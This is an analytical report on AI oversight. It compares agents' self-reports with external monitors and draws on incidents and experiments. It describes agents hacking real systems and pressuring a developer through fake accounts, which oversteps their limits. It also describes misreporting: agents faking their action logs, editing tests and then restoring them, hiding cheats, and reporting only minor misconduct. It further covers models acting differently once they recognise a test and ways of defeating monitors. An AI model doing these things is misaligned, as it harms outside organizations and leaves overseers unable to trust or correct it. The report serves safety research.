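The first alert came two weeks before the break-in. Responders identified the right evaluation and the message board, but on-call staff advised there was no need to stop. After the second alert, leaders responsible for incidents still didn't realize what the agents' messages meant. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

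No agent told a human, and when Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts, they found at most six in which an agent considered doing so. One agent decided that reporting exposed passwords wasn't its task, while another saw nobody to report them to. Many recognized that they didn't have permission for the attack.

The agents' reasoning revealed much more. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running then. This is plausible, because the agents often discussed their cheating openly. But OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behavior with hindsight, and the outside investigators did not check the claims in its report. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had stopped the agents, which nobody did on June 27. Davies and Bearman add that this safeguard works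 only as long as models' reasoning can be monitored.

#### When agents alter the record

The agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts to check for cheating, so they developed ways to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. Wijk and colleagues found altered results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. The cases they noticed were small experiments, and setting up the trick left visible traces, but they could not rule out subtler cases.

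OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two accounts may concern different runs or different logs. Either way, an overseer can't assume that a record is independent of the agent just because it lists actions. In this incident, the agents tampered with the record of their actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, so the reasoning was in some respects more revealing than the record.

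The investigators spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of the large volume of evidence. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

#### Responding in time

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The target for pausing work matters as much as the target for notifying staff. In another OpenAI case that Rein cites, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing its work three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

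### What Anthropic found in its old records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found that its models had compromised systems at three organizations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment open to the internet. CyberScoop reports that two of the three organizations had not noticed.

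That search missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, a January break-in that was discovered only in August, when staff were gathering transcripts for METR. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other incident as serious.

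In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar asked whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before July 23, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the logs. Anthropic had not answered when first asked.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed less serious cases on real websites. Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed restrictions on data access, and used link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

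On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and that the Philadelphia police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. Because agents that use websites routinely fill in forms, a monitor would have had to recognize that the information was false and that real investigators might receive it to flag this one.

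The table shows what finally revealed each case and what had failed to do so.

| Case | What revealed it to the developer | What had not been enough |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | A security alert, then stolen passwords in saved files | Two earlier alerts |
| Claude at three organizations | A search of old transcripts, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Security at two of the organizations |
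| Claude's January break-in | Gathering transcripts for METR | The first search of old transcripts |
| The false police tip | Anthropic's own later investigation | The website's spam filter, which stopped the tip but didn't identify the sender |

### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. A boy who sees his aunt at a party may behave well all evening, but his parents would learn little from this about how he behaves when he knows nobody is watching.

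For a model, the misconduct rate in a set of tests is:

observed rate = r × a + (1 − r) × u

Suppose a model recognizes 80% of tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves in 5% of the tests it takes for real work. Its observed misconduct rate would be 1%. If it never suspected a test in real use, its rate there would be 5%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 1% estimate more precise, but wouldn't bring it closer to 5%.

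Anthropic has seen signs of this problem. Willison quotes the company as saying that it chose not to report full results from one set of extreme scenarios because Claude Haiku 4.5 had often said it recognized them as tests. Anthropic suspected that the model also recognized others without saying so. Upstox quotes Anthropic as finding that suspecting a test had a "moderate effect" on Claude Opus 4.6, generally making it comply better with safety expectations. Anthropic still thought its other evidence, including the model's behavior in pilot use and measurements of its internals, was enough to find important problems.

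The same uncertainty applies to a more serious case. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains the change.

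A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In one of the break-ins that Anthropic found in July, Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the real internet but, according to CyberScoop, rejected that conclusion, citing the system's 2026 date as proof of a simulation. Believing that it was in a test did not make it behave better, because the test called for attacking systems.

Good conduct under observation still has some value. Monitoring may deter a model from misbehaving, as it seems to deter some adolescents. But this possible deterrent effect is a reason to monitor real use as well, where the overseer needs the model to behave well.

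### How far outsiders can rely on the evidence

Most people who have to judge a model's safety can't inspect its logs or activations, so they depend on what the developer reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in its models. It describes the company's monitoring and acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

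METR's review tested whether this evidence would convince somebody outside Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected the risk if it were higher.

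METR's reviewers had read an internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. Those examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an outsider with only the public version could easily have trusted the monitoring too much. Even the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's written account. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

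METR had much deeper access, including to extensive unpublished data, for a November review of a different risk, that AI systems would greatly speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

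## Deciding how much to rely on disclosure

A developer has to divide a limited budget between collecting a model's reports on its own conduct and checking that conduct in other ways. Research on families can guide this decision only if models resemble children in the ways that affect disclosure.

### How far the comparison holds

People have compared AI systems to children since at least 1950, when Alan Turing wrote about "child machines", but mostly to ask how to raise AI systems well. In *Theories of Parenting and Their Application to Artificial Intelligence*, Croeser and Eckersley (2019) urged AI researchers to learn from parents who nurture a child's differences and question their own power over the child. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) proposes "autonomy-supporting parenting", in which developers guide an AI system strongly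 at first and gradually let it make more of its own decisions. The paper predicts that this would reduce reward hacking and deception, but acknowledges that the idea still needs testing.

*Can't we just train it to act like a human?* rejects the comparison between AI and children. It argues that children respond to their upbringing as they do because of how human brains work, and that an AI that imitates people need not share those responses, just as an AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't become drunk. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a critique of De Kai's book *Raising AI*, disputes who the parents are. It describes engineers as the early parents, the companies that deploy a model as the later ones, and users as only the surrounding community.

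None of these works draws on the research on parental monitoring, so they leave open whether its findings apply to models. Those findings presuppose that parent and child have a lasting relationship and some shared interests, that the child knows what she did, and that her parents have not trained her to disclose it.

Users and AI models mostly lack the lasting relationship that parents and children have. A girl whose parents take away her phone after she admits that her friends were drinking will remember this the next time she considers telling them something. A model usually starts a task with no memory of earlier ones, so one user's reaction to an admission can't make it less likely to admit something to the next user unless that reaction enters its training. Training may also replace the model. Croeser and Eckersley point out that children remain more or less the same people after a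 lesson, whereas retraining can discard what an earlier model had acquired.

Parents and a daughter who disagree about a party still both want her to get home safely. A model's training may also give it aims that overlap with its developer's, but an overseer looking for hidden behavior can't assume it has, because the model's aims are part of what is in doubt.

Models are most like children in knowing what they did, at least while the record of their actions is still in their context. Their explanations of why they did it are less reliable.

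The assumption that the recipient has not trained the disclosure fails completely, because developers can push it in either direction. OpenAI found that strong supervision of a model's reasoning can teach it to hide its intent, while rewards for honest confessions are meant to make it more open. A new version of a model may therefore disclose more or less than the old one even if its conduct is the same.

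### What developers can do that parents cannot

The same control over models lets developers learn the truth in ways no parent can. They can reward admissions, as OpenAI's confession training does, and measure the model's activations. They can also stage the same opportunity to misbehave hundreds of times and count how often the model misbehaves.

Another advantage is that developers can rerun a case with a detail changed, whereas parents can't replay Saturday evening with a later curfew to find out whether their daughter would still have lied. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a training method that depends on such reruns. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a second role, called the observer, which answers questions about what the model did or would do. For one type of training question, they changed part of a prompt and asked the observer how likely the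 model was to behave in a certain way. They then ran the model on the changed prompt several times and rewarded the observer for estimates close to the actual frequency, so nobody had to judge whether its answers sounded honest.

The questions to the observer also stay out of the text the model reads when it continues its task, so asking them doesn't influence what it does next. A daughter whose father asks about a party will remember the question, and it may influence what she does.

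Not every overseer has all these powers. A company that rents access to a model can request reports, log actions, plant tests and rerun tasks, but it normally can't read activations or decide how the developer rewards admissions.

Developers can test models directly, so they have little reason to infer a model's behavior from a child's. An experiment by Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, shows how such an inference can go wrong. They put AI agents in teams of three, gave each agent a coding task with one faulty test, and told them not to discuss their tasks. Criminological research on people suggested two predictions. One was that agents would cheat more if a teammate, scripted by the researchers, announced that it had cheated. This prediction was correct. After the announcement, 66.2% cheated, compared with 62.9% when the teammate was silent,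 and the difference was clearer when the researchers compared agents of the same model on the same task.

The other prediction was that agents would post fewer forbidden messages if they were told that a human auditor reviewed the team chat, but the share that posted them rose from 3.2% to 6.3%. Most of the messages pointed out the faulty test and some addressed the team lead, so the agents may have treated the auditor as someone to report to.

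Research on families can suggest hypotheses about AI models, such as that asking increases disclosure or that surveillance reduces it, but it is not evidence that these hypotheses are true of models.

### Counting the cases that both methods miss

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs and misbehaves in 100 of them. The developer asks for a report after every run and also uses an external monitor. Misconduct goes unnoticed only if the agent doesn't report it and the monitor doesn't catch it:

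missed cases = 100 × (1 − r) × (1 − m)

Here r is the share of misconduct that the agent reports, and m is the share of *unreported* misconduct that the monitor catches. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | r | m | Agent reports | Monitor adds | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open agent, good monitor | 0.9 | 0.6 | 90 | 6 | 4 |
| Open agent, poor monitor | 0.9 | 0.2 | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Agent that conceals, poor monitor | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 | 18 | 72 |

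While the agent is open about its misconduct, replacing a good monitor with a poor one adds only four missed cases. If the agent starts to conceal its misconduct, the poor monitor misses 72 cases, compared with 36 for the good one.

Monitoring also takes reviewers' time. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the monitor flags 495 of the 9,900 innocent runs, and reviewing them at ten minutes each takes about 83 hours. If the agent is open, that is roughly 14 hours for each additional case a good monitor catches and 41 hours for each one a poor monitor catches. A developer with the poor monitor might reasonably decide to switch it off. But if the agent then began to conceal its misconduct, the developer would miss 90 cases instead of 72 and be less likely to notice that anything had changed.

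#### Why the monitor's average score can mislead

A monitor's average detection rate includes misconduct that the agent reports anyway. Suppose an agent reports 90 of its 100 cases of misconduct. A monitor that looks for obvious tricks catches 72 of those 90 but only 2 of the other 10, for an average of 74%. A second monitor, designed to find changes that the agent's report leaves out, catches 18 of the 90 and 6 of the other 10, for an average of 24%. Despite its lower average, the second monitor combined with the agent's reports leaves 4 cases undetected, compared with 8 for the first.

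Using the 74% average as m would give an estimate of only 2.6 unnoticed cases, about a third of the true number. This error is likely in practice because obvious tricks are easy both for the agent to describe and for a monitor to spot. A high r can mislead in the same way if the agent reports misconduct that anyone would have found.

Developers can seldom get m from published scores. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) measures the miss rates and false-alarm rates of 22 models used as monitors, which can help a developer choose a monitor, but m also depends on what a particular agent leaves out of its reports. Lee and colleagues compared monitors with self-reports, but they counted what monitors missed among the cases that agents reported, so their results don't give m either.

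In another experiment, Lee and colleagues repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions to defeat each safeguard. Describing the harmful task as routine compliance work reduced the agent's reports, while hiding harmful steps among many harmless ones weakened the monitor. A strategy that defeated one safeguard tended not to defeat the other, so using both left the least misconduct undetected. This suggests that a monitor can remain useful even when the agent reports less, at least against the attacks they tried.

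#### Estimating m with planted tests

A developer can estimate m by planting opportunities to misbehave and measuring what fraction of the unreported misconduct the monitor catches. This takes many test cases when the agent is open, because it leaves little misconduct unreported. If an agent reports 90% of its misconduct, 200 cases of misconduct will leave only about 20 unreported. A monitor that catches 12 of those has an estimated m of 0.6, but with so few cases the true value could easily be anywhere from about 0.39 to 0.78. An agent that cheats on 43% of faulty exercises, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in Ghosh's main experiment, would need about 460 exercises to produce the 200 cases.

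How well a monitor works may also depend on why the agent stayed silent. In Ghosh's comparison of detection methods, the agents disclosed all 55 cheats when they had to write a final report, which left no unreported cases to test a monitor on. While they were still working, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mentioned none of their 52 cheats. An AI judge that read the full record caught every cheat, but these agents had only stayed silent, and their code was plain. A monitor may do much worse when an agent tries to hide what it did. The developer should therefore also estimate m on agents with instructions or incentives to conceal their cheating, and treat either estimate as too optimistic if the agents may have recognized the tests.

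### When monitoring prevents misconduct

The formula does not account for deterrence, though monitoring seemed to deter misconduct among the adolescents whom Pelham and colleagues surveyed. If monitoring prevents 30 of the 100 cases, and r is 0.9 and m is 0.2, the number missed falls from 8 to 5.6 (70 × 0.1 × 0.8).

This assumes that monitoring prevents reported and unreported misconduct equally. If the agent would have admitted all 30 prevented cases, the developer would still miss 8. The benefit would also disappear if information about the monitor made the agent less open. With 70 cases left, a fall in r from 0.9 to just under 0.86 would bring the number missed back to 8.

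Ghosh's experiments provide the best evidence that a warning can deter a model. On the same 60 faulty exercises, Sonnet 5.5 cheated 22 times without a warning, 8 times when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, and 6 times when told only "This session is recorded." The warnings did not measurably change its performance on ordinary exercises. To test whether the cheating would move elsewhere, Ghosh also gave the model a second command tool and falsely described it as unrecorded. The model then cheated on 4 of the 60 exercises, but never through that tool.

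The most effective instruction told the model not to special-case tests and did not mention monitoring. With that instruction, the model cheated only once. The warnings that did mention monitoring may therefore have worked by reminding the model that cheating was not allowed, so a developer should try a plain instruction before concluding that monitoring reduced the cheating.

Results from other models are weaker. Ozer and Nti told agents that a human auditor would review every file change, but the effect on cheating was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing several hypotheses. In the later team experiment, agents cheated slightly less when told that an auditor read their chat, but Ozer and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory.

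A model also can't respond to monitoring that leaves no trace in anything it reads. *Mind the GAP* (2026) compared models with and without silent monitoring and found no difference in their conduct, though it could have missed a difference of less than about 10 percentage points. When the monitoring system enforced its rules by blocking forbidden actions, models attempted them as often as before, but less of the protected information reached their answers.

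### The case for relying more on disclosure

The best argument for disclosure is that a model can draw on information that no outside reader has. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* supports this with results from an observer that shares a network with the model it describes. Across five tests of misbehavior such as lying under pressure and reward hacking, the observer had an average AUC of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for a more capable outside model that read the transcripts and 0.776 for asking the original model. Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, so the observer's advantage seems to come largely from the shared network.

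Training the observer also made the model easier for other methods to monitor, so a developer does not have to choose between the two sources of evidence. But the test of reward hacking contained only 40 cases, and when the observer reasoned before answering, it did only about as well as an outside monitor. The researchers also trained it for accuracy, so its success is weak evidence about models that have learned to deceive.

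Disclosure also takes little effort to request. Asking for a final report takes only one extra message, and in Ghosh's experiments it exposed twice as many cheats as fixed rules that scanned the log. An overseer can then question the model further, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitoring the reasoning that follows such questions can improve detection.

### The case against

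The main argument against relying on disclosure is that models may report least when the misconduct is worst. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) gave four models tools for reporting their own misbehavior to an AI or human monitor during a task. The models had not been specially trained to report. A separate AI judge read each session and decided which cases called for a report and how severe they were.

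When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of these cases on average and never reported a high-severity one. When reports counted toward their evaluation, the models filed more reports than there were cases, but nearly all the additional reports concerned minor cases. When the models could choose between an AI monitor and human monitors of different ranks, they mostly reported to the AI or the most junior human, and almost never to the most senior.

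Golchin and Wetter interpret this as unwillingness to disclose, but their evidence is incomplete. Much of the misbehavior consisted of being swayed by a hint or a personal detail, which a model may not notice. They also describe a case that the judge considered severe but the model reported as minor, so the absence of severe reports may partly reflect understatement. However, an understated report may be little more useful than none to an overseer who reviews severe reports first.

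A high average r can conceal this pattern. Suppose that, of the 100 cases, the agent reports all 90 minor ones and none of the 10 serious ones. Its r is still 0.9. With m at 0.2, the developer misses 8 cases, all of them serious.

Requiring reports isn't a reliable solution. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models on questions with planted hints. The models almost never mentioned the hints unprompted, but they admitted noticing them when asked. Requiring them to report hints worked, but it also produced false reports. If an agent wrongly confessed in 3% of the 9,900 runs without misconduct, reviewers would have another 297 cases to examine.

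Disclosure can also fail in many agents at once. If one girl becomes secretive, children in other families do not change. But thousands of agents may be copies of the same model, so a single training run that teaches the model to conceal misconduct could lower r in all of them.

The argument for relying on disclosure seems stronger for minor misconduct, because disclosure requires few resources and is often informative. When the misconduct is serious, the risk that many models could suddenly stop disclosing at the same time outweighs good average results, especially since most of those results come from models with no strong reason to conceal anything.

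### A procedure ordered by stakes

The developer should first assess how much harm an agent could do with its access, whether anybody could reverse that harm, and whether the harm would become obvious without a report. The agent's own rating of severity should not affect this assessment.

| Stakes | Example | Role of disclosure | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Drafting code that a person will read before using it | May be enough | Planted tests for each new version of the model |
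| Medium | Changing a company's working software, with backups | Directs further checks | A monitor on every run, and a random sample of runs with clean reports |
| High | Moving money or deleting records permanently | Never the only safeguard | Limited access, checks before dangerous actions, and logs the agent can't alter |

When the stakes are low, the developer should request a report after every run and ask specifically about shortcuts, failed checks and anything left undone. With r at 0.9, ten of the 100 cases would go unnoticed. This may be acceptable if each would take less time to repair than the roughly 14 hours of review needed to catch it with a good monitor. The developer can use the planted tests to check whether r is still 0.9 after an update.

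When the stakes are medium, reviewers can use an agent's reports to decide where to look first. If the agent admits to special-casing one test, for example, they can search its other work for the same trick and rerun the task with a corrected test. But reviewers who follow only the agent's reports will miss any misconduct it leaves out, so they also need to check some runs in which it reported nothing.

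A random sample will catch few cases. If the agent reports 90 of its 100 cases, a sample of 500 clean-looking runs will contain only half an unreported case on average. If it starts reporting only 10 of every 100, the same sample will contain four or five. Finding several in one sample would be a good reason to suspect that the agent has become less open and to treat its work as high-stakes until the developer knows why.

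When the stakes are high, the developer should plan as if r were zero. Reports are still worth collecting, because an admission may reveal something that every other safeguard missed, but the developer should never allow an action or skip a check because a report is clean. The agent must also be unable to alter the evidence. In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet 5.5 edited the faulty test so that it would pass, ran it, and restored the original. The final files looked untouched, and only the log outside the agent's reach showed what had happened.

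Even a monitor with an m of 0.6 would miss 40 of 100 cases if the agent reported nothing. That hardly matters if the cases are misspelled file names, but it is far too many if they are permanent deletions. To guard against those, the developer should require a person to approve each deletion, or not give the agent permission to delete anything.
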